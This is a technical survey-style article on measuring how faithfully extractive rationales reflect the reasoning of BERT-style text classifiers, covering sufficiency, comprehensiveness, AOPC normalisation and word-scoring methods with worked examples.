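# Faithfulness of extractive rationales for text classifiers: measures, scoring methods and rationale types

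## Extractive rationales and the meaning of faithfulness

In natural language processing (NLP), an extractive rationale is a set of words from a text that a person or program offers as the reason for a classifier's prediction about that text. The rationale is faithful to the degree that the classifier relied on those words. Faithfulness matters most when predictions have consequences. A doctor or judge may need to know what a prediction is based on, and a developer may need to know whether a model uses a sensitive feature such as gender.

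### What a text classifier computes

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me," a sentiment classifier might return 0.94 for "positive" and 0.06 for "negative" (all figures for this review are made up). The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which here is "positive".

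Most classifiers in this literature follow the design that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. The network then computes a vector for each token, layer by layer, and at every layer each vector takes in information from all the others. Only the final vector of the classification token, C, feeds the prediction. The classifier multiplies C by a matrix W with one row per class, and the softmax function turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one:

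p = softmax(CWᵀ)

Only W is new for each task. The rest comes from pre-training, during which the network learns to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts W and the rest of the network together.

Such a classifier is hard to explain because it mixes information between tokens. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "superb" may carry information about "but" or "plot" or any other word. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that a score for such a vector reflects unknown interactions among all the words, so colouring each word by its score can mislead.

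### What counts as a rationale

For the film review, one rationale would be the two words "superb" and "moved". Another would be the phrase "acting is superb". Both are extractive because their words come from the review. An abstractive explanation would give the reason in new sentences.

The modern formulation goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which requires a rationale to be short and coherent, and to be enough by itself for nearly the same prediction as the whole text. In its example, a beer reviewer gives five stars for appearance, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) likewise defines a rationale as short yet sufficient. A broader definition is more convenient, in which a rationale is any subset of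 the text that someone puts forward as the reason, good or bad. If rationales had to be good by definition, there would be nothing to test.

Both of these papers built select-then-predict classifiers, in which an extracting part picks the rationale and a predicting part receives nothing else. A post hoc rationale comes from a classifier that has read the full text. Jain and colleagues call the select-then-predict design faithful by construction, because no other words could have influenced the predicting part. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the extracting part chose those words or how the predicting part uses them. The guarantee also doesn't help someone who already has a classifier that reads whole texts and wants to know why it predicted "positive". Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, left select-then-predict systems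 out of their comparison for this reason. The faithfulness of post hoc rationales is in doubt for every text, and most of the work on measuring faithfulness concerns this type of rationale.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) use much the same words in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set a weaker requirement for extractive rationales, calling them faithful only if they match the parts of the input the model relied on most. Such a rationale identifies the words that mattered but not how the classifier combined them.

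Plausibility is the degree to which a rationale convinces people, or matches the words they would mark themselves. Suppose the 0.94 for the film review rests mainly on the word "ending", because people who mentioned the ending in the training data had mostly liked the film. A rationale made up of "superb" and "moved" would then be plausible but unfaithful. The faithful rationale would be the single word "ending", which hardly anyone would find convincing.

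The user study by Jain and colleagues shows that readers' approval of an extract has little to do with any model. The researchers showed crowd workers extracts from 100 film reviews and asked them to guess the sentiment and rate how easy each extract was to read. Some extracts were passages that people had marked as evidence, others were unbroken passages picked at random, and no classifier helped choose either kind. The random passages scored 3.80 out of 5 for readability, against 3.82 for the human-marked ones. Workers guessed the sentiment correctly for 84% of the random passages and 99% of the human-marked ones.

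A rationale can also be faithful to the classifier without matching the reasons a person would give. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and extracted rationales from the case documents. The rationales did well on automatic tests of faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons of legal experts. The expert comparison covered only ten cases, with one expert marking passages and another judging them. Such a result is possible because a classifier can predict a court's decisions from features that no lawyer would accept as grounds.

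Whether plausibility or faithfulness matters depends on how the rationale is used. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Here a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be worse than an unconvincing one, because the judge is more likely to trust it without good reason.

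Faithfulness is also independent of whether the prediction is right. Suppose the classifier calls the film review negative, with probability 0.7. If a faithful rationale is the word "plot", the developer learns that the model has probably linked dwelling on the plot with negative reviews. The rationale "plot drags" would look more sensible, but it would hide this fault if the classifier did not rely on "drags". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give this kind of debugging as one of the main reasons for wanting faithfulness, since an unfaithful explanation of an error leads the developer to correct the wrong thing.

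### Why people cannot judge it, and why it comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. An experimenter who has planted a shortcut in the training data is an exception, because they know part of what the model relies on, and some later tests use this knowledge. The measurement should also not use the correct labels, since these bring in people's views of what the model ought to do. Chrysostomou and Aletras follow this rule when they remove a rationale and count how many predictions change, comparing the new predictions with the classifier's original ones and not with the true labels.

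Testing whether explanations help people with a task does not show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct predictions. But the highlights have no connection with how the model arrived at its output.

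The remaining option is to test the explanation against the model's behaviour, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of this kind. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that when a model treats two similar texts alike, the explanations should also be alike. The third, linearity, matters most for extractive rationales. It holds that some parts of the input are more important than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests that delete words or keep only a few depend on this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, and even simple phrases can violate it. In "not superb", for example, the contribution of "superb" depends on "not".

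By 2020, researchers were mostly using such tests to find a case where an assumption failed for some method, and then concluding that the method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so every method must fail somewhere. The film review, for example, has 13 words and therefore 8,191 possible rationales, but a classifier could weigh and combine those words in unlimited ways, so different reasoning must sometimes produce the same rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful a method is, and where. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful for some region of inputs, which could be as small as a single text.

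The case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree seems right, but it shows only that every method sometimes fails, not how often. Jacovi and Goldberg also left the scale for others to work out, and this has proved difficult. The common measures compare the classifier's prediction on the full text with its prediction on either the text without the rationale or the rationale alone. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two comparisons can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that a third well-known measure can disagree with either. They attribute this to the definition of faithfulness, which leaves open which comparisons should count and how to combine them, and they think the intended use has to settle these choices. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contains a similar complaint, that most work defines faithfulness informally or through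 one particular test. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, considers how to validate faithfulness measures an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every test relies on a proxy for it.

### The datasets and models

Five English datasets recur in the experiments. The lengths below are averages from Chrysostomou and Aletras, except for the Movie Reviews figure, which is from DeYoung and colleagues and is in tokens.

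| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Classes | Average length | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 18 words | 9,613 |
| AG News | Whether a news item is about science, sports, business or the world | 4 | 36 words | 127,600 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 3 | 363 words | 7,193 |
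| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is true or false | 2 | 305 words | 32,091 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a whole film review is positive or negative | 2 | 774 tokens | 2,000 |

The last three also belong to ERASER, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each label. ERASER includes the full articles for Evidence Inference, at nearly 4,800 tokens each, but most comparisons use the abstracts. How much text people mark depends on their instructions. The marks cover about 9% of the text in the Movie Reviews training set, but they covered 19% when DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the evidence in 50 reviews.

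The models are BERT and two variants of it. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but changes the pre-training, and SciBERT was trained on scientific text. Jain and colleagues used BERT for SST and AG News, RoBERTa for MultiRC and SciBERT for Evidence Inference, and Chrysostomou and Aletras used the same pairings. These models accept up to 512 tokens at a time, so for Movie Reviews researchers had to add another network to combine the pieces of each review. Chrysostomou and Aletras report a macro F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight) of about 94 out of 100 on AG News but only 73 on MultiRC, so rationales for MultiRC quite often explain incorrect predictions.

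BERT comes in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Most controlled comparisons from 2020 to 2022 used models of about this size, so their findings apply primarily to small fine-tuned classifiers. Such models are still in use. Namazov and colleagues, for example, chose a legal version of BERT because it classified their cases better than two newer models did. The same kind of test also works on large language models, but it is computationally demanding because the model must be run again on each reduced text. For this reason, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports results on only 200 texts per dataset.

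### Three choices

Extracting a post hoc rationale from one of these classifiers requires three choices. Chrysostomou and Aletras observe that practitioners usually make them ad hoc, once for a whole dataset.

The scoring method gives each word a number for its importance to the prediction. Suppose one method gives "superb" 0.35, "moved" 0.20, "acting" 0.12, "is" 0.02 and every other word at most 0.05 in the film review. Another method may well rank the words differently.

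The next choice is the rationale's length. A one-word rationale would be "superb", and a three-word rationale would add two more words. Jain and colleagues set the length for each dataset to the average share of the text that people had marked, rounded to the nearest ten per cent, and used 20% where no marks existed. That gives about four words for an SST sentence and about 60 for a MultiRC passage. This convention is practical but odd given Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because the amount of text that people need to justify a label doesn't show how much a classifier used.

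Finally, rationales differ in type. A top-k rationale consists of the k highest-scored words, wherever they appear in the text. For k = 3, these are "acting", "superb" and "moved". A contiguous rationale is the span of k consecutive words with the highest total score. Here that is "acting is superb", with a total of 0.49, which leaves out "moved" even though that word has the second-highest score in the review. Namazov and colleagues allowed only contiguous rationales of at least five tokens, because they considered a single token very unlikely to be a meaningful reason in a legal case. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared six scoring methods and both types, which allows up to twelve different rationales for one prediction at any given length.

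## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness: comparing predictions on full and reduced text

Of the two common measures of faithfulness, sufficiency compares the classifier's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the rationale alone, and comprehensiveness compares it with the confidence on everything except the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues defined both in ERASER as differences in probability:

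sufficiency = p(full) − p(rationale)

comprehensiveness = p(full) − p(rest)

Here p is always the probability of the class the classifier predicted on the full text. If that class was "positive", p(rest) is the probability of "positive" on the remaining words, even if the classifier predicts "negative" on those words.

If the probability is 0.95 on the full text, 0.80 on the rationale alone and 0.60 on the text without the rationale, sufficiency is 0.15 and comprehensiveness is 0.35. Low sufficiency is good because the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction, while high comprehensiveness is good because the classifier loses confidence without the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a more sufficient rationale has a lower score. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, prefer to interpret the score as "contextual impact", the effect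 of the words outside the rationale.

Both measures can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the classifier becomes more confident without the rationale, which is a bad sign if the rationale is meant to be the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency, where the classifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, is less worrying. In one SST sentence, Kamp and colleagues found a higher probability of "positive" for the words "the greatest family-oriented" than for the whole sentence, which suggests that the other words moved the prediction towards "negative". Such a rationale contains the evidence for the prediction but omits the evidence against it. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reader wants from a rationale.

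Computing both measures takes only two more runs of the classifier per rationale. But the measures need a definite set of words, so DeYoung and colleagues kept the k highest-scored words, with k set to the average length of the human-marked rationales in the dataset. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports the two ERASER measures alongside more recent "soft" versions, which avoid the cut-off by perturbing each word according to its weight instead of keeping or deleting it.

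### Averaging over rationale lengths

Testing at a single rationale length can favour one scoring method over another, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged over several lengths, an idea they took from work on image classifiers. If one removes words in order of importance and plots the probability of the predicted class, a good ordering makes the curve drop early and leaves a large area above it. The measure is therefore called the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. DeYoung and colleagues approximated this area with five rationales, made up of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

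Suppose removing these five rationales lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40. The falls are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.55, and their average is 0.244. The AOPC version of sufficiency works the same way, with the classifier reading only the top 1% of words, then the top 5%, and so on. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are still good. Four of the five lengths are 20% or less, so methods score well mostly by putting the important words right at the top.

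The ERASER formula divides by six instead of five because its sum also includes an empty rationale. Removing an empty rationale doesn't change the prediction, so this term adds zero to comprehensiveness and the example comes to 0.203. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same five lengths but divides by five. The choice of divisor doesn't affect how scoring methods rank within a study, but it matters when comparing figures across papers. Rounding also affects scores on short texts. In an average SST sentence of 18 words, both 1% and 5% are less than one word, so two of the five terms test the same single word if rounded up, or nothing if rounded down.

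### Normalising by the baseline input

A comprehensiveness of 0.35 means little without knowing how much confidence the classifier had to lose. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 when it reads nothing at all, then even removing the entire text would lower 0.95 by only 0.45. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, call this fall the null difference:

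null difference = p(full) − p(baseline)

The baseline input contains no information. Carton and colleagues used an empty text, and Chrysostomou and Aletras later used a sequence of zeros. The null difference depends on the classifier and the class, because a classifier trained on many more examples of one class will tend to predict that class by default.

Carton and colleagues first set negative values to zero and reversed sufficiency by subtracting it from 1, so that higher is better. They then rescaled both measures by the null difference. The result simplifies to:

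normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(full) − p(rationale)] / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(full) − p(rest)] / null difference

| Measure | Better direction | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sufficiency | Lower | 0.15 |
| Reversed sufficiency, not normalised | Higher | 0.85 |
| Normalised sufficiency | Higher | 0.67 |
| Raw comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.35 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.78 |

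With a null difference of 0.45, normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.15/0.45 = 0.67, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35/0.45 = 0.78. The rationale alone recovers two thirds of the confidence that the full text adds to the baseline, and removing the rationale eliminates 78% of it. The reversed form without normalisation commonly causes confusion, because a sufficiency of 0.85 in one paper and 0.15 in another may describe the same rationale.

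Normalised scores are meant to run from 0 to 1, but they can fall outside this range. If removing the rationale lowers the probability to 0.40 instead of 0.60, raw comprehensiveness is 0.55 and the normalised value is 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. This can easily happen in a text with evidence on both sides. Without its praise, the film review from the previous section still contains the complaint that the plot drags, and a classifier may well assign it a lower positive probability than an empty text. Carton and colleagues clip such values to 1, which keeps scores within the range but gives this rationale the same score as one whose removal lowers the probability only to 0.50.

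A more serious problem arises when the classifier is as confident on the baseline input as on the full text. The formulas are then undefined because they divide by the null difference, which is zero. If the null difference is tiny, their results mean very little. For example, if the classifier's confidence is 0.95 on the full text, 0.94 on the baseline and 0.93 on both reduced texts, sufficiency is −1 and comprehensiveness is 2. Clipping turns these into the worst and best possible scores.

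Carton and colleagues studied a RoBERTa classifier that looks for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" by default. Annotators had marked nothing in harmless comments, so the human rationale was empty. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the empty rationale had a reversed sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0, so the raw scores make it look almost perfectly sufficient. Normalisation corrects this by giving an empty rationale a sufficiency of 0. But the null difference for this comment is only 0.029, so a change of one percentage point in the probability would move a normalised score by about 0.34. It also isn't obvious what the right score would be, because no words in the comment are the reason for a default prediction. Anyone who uses normalised scores should probably report how many texts have a null difference close to zero and how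 they treated them.

### Redundant words and words that work together

The same rationale can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse, as two toy classifiers for negative film reviews illustrate. Each assigns "negative" a probability of 0.9 if the text contains the evidence that classifier uses and 0.2 otherwise, including when the text is empty.

A rationale can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a classifier predicts "negative" when a text contains either "dull" or "boring". For "A dull and boring film", the rationale "dull" is fully sufficient, because the probability of "negative" stays at 0.9 when the classifier is given only that word. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because removing "dull" leaves "boring", which keeps the probability at 0.9. Another classifier predicts "negative" only when a text contains both "not" and "good".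 Removing "not" from "The film is not good" lowers the probability to 0.2, so the rationale "not" is as comprehensive as possible. But it is completely insufficient, because the probability is also 0.2 when the classifier is given only "not".

| Words the classifier needs | Rationale | Raw sufficiency (lower is better) | Raw comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" or "boring" | "dull" | 0 | 0 |
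| "dull" or "boring" | "dull", "boring" | 0 | 0.7 |
| "not" and "good" | "not" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "not" and "good" | "not", "good" | 0 | 0.7 |

Only a rationale with both words scores well on both measures, which is a good reason to report them together, as DeYoung and colleagues do. A poor score on one measure can also have more than one cause. Zero comprehensiveness may mean that the classifier did not use the rationale, or that it did but the remaining text was enough for the same prediction.

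The full text, used as its own rationale, gets perfect normalised scores on both measures, because its sufficiency is 0 and its comprehensiveness equals the null difference. Comparisons between rationales therefore make sense only at equal length or with a penalty for length.

Carton and colleagues proposed detecting such padding by deleting a growing share of the rationale's words at random, from none to all in steps of 5%, and recording how fast the two normalised scores fall. If the words are redundant, sufficiency falls slowly because the surviving words are still enough, while comprehensiveness falls fast because each deleted word goes back into the remaining text and supports the prediction there. The toy rationale "dull", "boring" behaves this way. The pattern is reversed for words that depend on each other, such as "not" and "good". If both scores fall slowly, the rationale contains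 many irrelevant words, and if both fall fast, it is concise.

For human-marked rationales and RoBERTa, the curves suggested redundancy in the three datasets where the classifier judges a single text (SST, Movie Reviews and the Wikipedia comments). They suggested dependence in MultiRC, where the annotators marked two to four sentences that a reader has to combine, and in E-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, both scores fell fast. Carton and colleagues interpret this as irrelevance, though under their own scheme this pattern indicates a concise rationale. The differences between the datasets are plausible, but as Carton and colleagues acknowledge, six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotators' instructions.

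### Measures based on the predicted label

Some measures count changes in the predicted label instead of changes in its probability. Chrysostomou and Aletras measure these label changes with a macro F1 score, treating the classifier's full-text predictions as the correct answers. The score is 1 if removing the rationales changes no label. Lower scores are better, because removing a faithful rationale should change the prediction. They got comparable results when they used the dataset's true labels as the reference.

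In the worked example with two classes, the label stays the same if the probability is still 0.60 after the rationale is removed, but changes if it drops to 0.40. The F1 measure therefore ignores a fall from 0.95 to 0.60, even though it counts 0.51 and 0.49 as different labels. Its advantages are that it doesn't depend on how the classifier spreads its probabilities and that it measures whether the decision would have been different, which users may care about more.

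Another label-based measure is the fraction of words removed, starting with the most important, before the label flips. Lower scores are better, and a text whose label never flips scores 1. Chan and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which removes only the most important word and counts the explanation as faithful if the label flips.

The toy classifiers show a weakness in both label-based measures. For "The film is not good", a correct ranking puts "not" and "good" first, and the label flips after one of the five words is removed, a score of 0.2. For "A dull and boring film", a correct ranking puts "dull" and "boring" first, but the label flips only after two words are removed, a score of 0.4. The strict version passes the first ranking and fails the second, although both are correct. No ranking could do better on the second text, because removing any single word leaves the label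 unchanged. The label-based measures also don't resolve disagreements between the other measures. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the explanation that ranks first by the fraction of words removed ranks last by sufficiency.

### How human-marked rationales score

Researchers often use human-marked rationales as a gold standard for judging extracted ones. If classifiers rely on the text that humans mark, human rationales should have good sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets with four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and RoBERTa. They used the clipped measures, with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better.

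The human-marked rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, their average comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. The same rationales had extremely low comprehensiveness for the simpler classifiers, so the higher sufficiency doesn't show that those classifiers reason more like people. A classifier that is never very confident loses little confidence when given only the rationale or only the rest of the text, so it tends to have good sufficiency and bad comprehensiveness whatever the rationale is.

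Individual texts closely resemble the toy cases. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotators marked only one. That rationale had a sufficiency of 1.0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.001, like "dull" without "boring". In an E-SNLI example, a man sits on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" on it in the other. The annotators marked "sits" and "laying", and the rationale had a comprehensiveness of 0.999 but a sufficiency of 0.002. Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric, because the two words are enough for a person to see the contradiction. That judgment seems too harsh. If the classifier needs more than those two words, a measure of faithfulness should give a low score, although the oddity of a two-word input may also have lowered the score.

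The scores also varied with the class and the length of training. In FEVER, removing the marked evidence changed predictions more for "refutes" than for "supports", but this difference largely disappeared after normalisation, so it came from the classifier's default prediction. Similar differences remained in Movie Reviews and MultiRC. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness continued to fluctuate, so two copies of a classifier with the same accuracy can give the same rationales different scores.

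Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, repeated the analysis in medicine. Their classifiers read cancer pathology reports and predict at which of 69 sites in the body the cancer started. The 99,125 rationales are passages that specialists highlighted in support of a diagnosis. They average about 14 words and cover roughly 4% of a report. These rationales had similar sufficiency to the non-clinical ones in Carton and colleagues' study but lower comprehensiveness.

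The likely reason is redundancy. Metzner and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on full reports, on reports without the highlighted passages, and on the passages alone. Their basic model reached an accuracy of 88.5% with full reports and 88.1% without the highlights, so the rest of a report nearly always contains enough to identify the site. With the highlights alone, accuracy was 80.1%. The specialists wrote these rationales when they disagreed with an automatic system's top-ranked diagnosis, so the reports may be harder than average.

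Sufficiency was better for common cancer sites than for rare ones, but comprehensiveness was worse for the common sites. Metzner and colleagues doubt that the specialists highlighted common cancers differently, and think it more likely that the classifier is more confident about classes that appear often in its training data. A high default probability for common classes would have this effect, because it shrinks the null difference. The study used the clipped measures without normalising them, so its results don't show how much of the pattern would remain after normalisation.

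Metzner and colleagues also tried using sufficiency to select good rationales to add to the training data, with inconsistent results. Dropping the least sufficient rationales raised the basic model's macro F1 from 57.1 to 58.6 out of 100, but a stricter threshold lowered a more elaborate model's score from 61.7 to 61.0. These results count against treating sufficiency as a general mark of quality. They aren't strong evidence against it as a measure of faithfulness, since a rationale can reflect what a classifier relies on without being useful for training it.

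Kamp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using raw sufficiency on six datasets and four small language models. On the same human-marked rationales, overall sufficiency was positive for BERT but negative for the newer ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues argue that the measure can rank explanations for one model but that its absolute value is hard to interpret.

### Comparing one classifier with another

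These scores depend on the classifier, which matters most when researchers claim that one model is easier to explain than another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC scores across models. It argues that all of these comparisons may be misleading because the best and worst possible scores differ between models.

They show this with four simple functions of four yes-or-no inputs. Each function returns 1 when all inputs are present and 0 when all are absent. To compute this version of AOPC, one removes the inputs one at a time until none is left and averages the fall in output over all the steps. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when inputs are removed from most to least important, and sufficiency is the AOPC when they are removed in the opposite order. The best possible comprehensiveness is therefore the highest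 AOPC any order can produce, and the best possible sufficiency is the lowest.

| How the function combines its inputs | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them, with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds them, with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if either of the first two is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
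| 0.7 if both of the first two are present, plus 0.3 if both of the last two are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the function in the top row, removing the inputs in order of decreasing weight lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The function in the second row averages 0.90 because a single input has most of the weight. The weights are the true importance of the inputs for both functions, so both explanations are perfectly faithful, yet the second scores much better. The last two rows are more complex versions of "dull or boring" and "not and good". Carton and colleagues' normalisation would not help here, because the null difference is 1 for all four functions.

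Real classifiers differ just as much. Edin and colleagues computed the AOPC limits for Yelp reviews of at most 12 words by trying every possible order of removal. The maximum was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp reviews. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one.

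Their remedy is to place each score between the limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The formula doesn't reverse sufficiency, so lower sufficiency remains better here, in contrast to Carton and colleagues' normalised form.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is infeasible for longer texts. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five partial orders was enough for most datasets. With that setting, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a data-centre graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. On AG News, the limits became stable only when the search kept 1,000 partial orders, which requires more than a million runs of the classifier for a typical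 news item of 37 words.

Edin and colleagues tested the effect on five datasets with twelve classifiers and eight scoring methods. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For rankings of scoring methods, the coefficients were between 0.81 and 0.99. For rankings of classifiers, they were as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness on AG News and 0.43 for sufficiency on SST. Raw scores are therefore reasonable for choosing between scoring methods for one classifier, but poor for deciding which of two classifiers has more faithful explanations.

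Normalising AOPC does not test whether the underlying measure captures faithfulness. A comprehensiveness score of 1 means that the search found no order of removal that lowers the classifier's confidence faster, but the ranking may still not faithfully describe how the classifier used the original text. Large differences between classifiers also remain after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best scoring method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier, both trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that violate the scoring methods' assumptions, but they did not test this.

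## How scoring methods assign importance to words

Scoring methods differ in what they measure and in how much computation they need. Even when a classifier is simple enough to understand completely, some methods, but not others, give a score of zero to the words that decide its prediction.

Take the "dull or boring" classifier from the previous section and simplify its outputs to 1 and 0. Let a be 1 if the review contains "dull" and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for "boring". The output for "negative" is then:

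f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

For "A dull and boring film", a + b is 2 but the output is only 1. The classifier is saturated, which means that more evidence cannot raise its output.

### Random scores and attention weights

Random scores require no runs of the classifier. Chan and colleagues give each word a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The scores serve as a control, because a method that does no better than chance reveals nothing about the classifier. Random scores can do well on one text by luck, so the comparison needs many texts. For example, a random three-word rationale for the 13-word film review contains "superb" 23% of the time.

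Attention weights are a by-product of the prediction. In each layer of BERT, every token's vector takes in a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. The network computes these weights (A) and averages (O) as follows:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

Q, K and V contain each token's query, key and value vectors, and d is the length of a key vector. Each row of A contains one token's weights, which are positive and sum to one. The classifier predicts from the classification token alone, so that token's row in the last layer is an obvious choice for the word scores. Computing them takes one forward pass, an ordinary run of the classifier.

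Attention weights show how a layer mixes information, but not how the mixture affects the prediction. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point out that attention is not specific to a class, so the same weights would have to explain both a "positive" and a "negative" prediction. The weights also leave out the value vectors. A word with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is close to zero.

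Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient makes the score specific to a class:

score of word i = αᵢ × ∂p/∂αᵢ

Here αᵢ is the attention weight, and the gradient ∂p/∂αᵢ is the rate at which the predicted class's probability changes with it. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the words. Their product with the weights estimates how far the probability would fall if each weight dropped to zero. But if the classifier is saturated above the attention layer, all the gradients are zero, and so are all the scores.

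### Gradients and word omission

The same idea works directly on the input. A classifier represents each token as an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Input times gradient multiplies each of these numbers by its gradient and adds up the products:

score of word i = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ × ∂p/∂xᵢⱼ

Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass. The score estimates how much the probability would fall if the word's whole embedding became zero, assuming the slope stays the same from the actual input to zero. This assumption fails in the saturated example. A slight change in a or b leaves a + b above 1, so both slopes are zero and each word scores 1 × 0 = 0.

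Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use nearly the same example to argue against gradients. Their function is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised the output. Substituting a + b for x gives the toy classifier.

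Smooth functions have a milder form of the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034.

Gradients can also give scores that are far too high. If a unit outputs max(0, x − 10) and x is just above 10, the output is barely above zero, but input times gradient gives x a score just above 10 and the constant a score of −10. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the DeepLIFT paper, gives this as a reason to replace gradients with differences from a baseline.

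Word omission avoids slopes altogether. It removes one word, runs the classifier again and records the fall:

score of word i = p(full text) − p(text without word i)

Scoring words by removing one at a time takes n + 1 forward passes for a text of n words, or about 306 for an average MultiRC passage. Each word's score equals the raw comprehensiveness of a rationale that consists of only that word. In the saturated example, each word scores 1 − min(1, 0 + 1) = 0.

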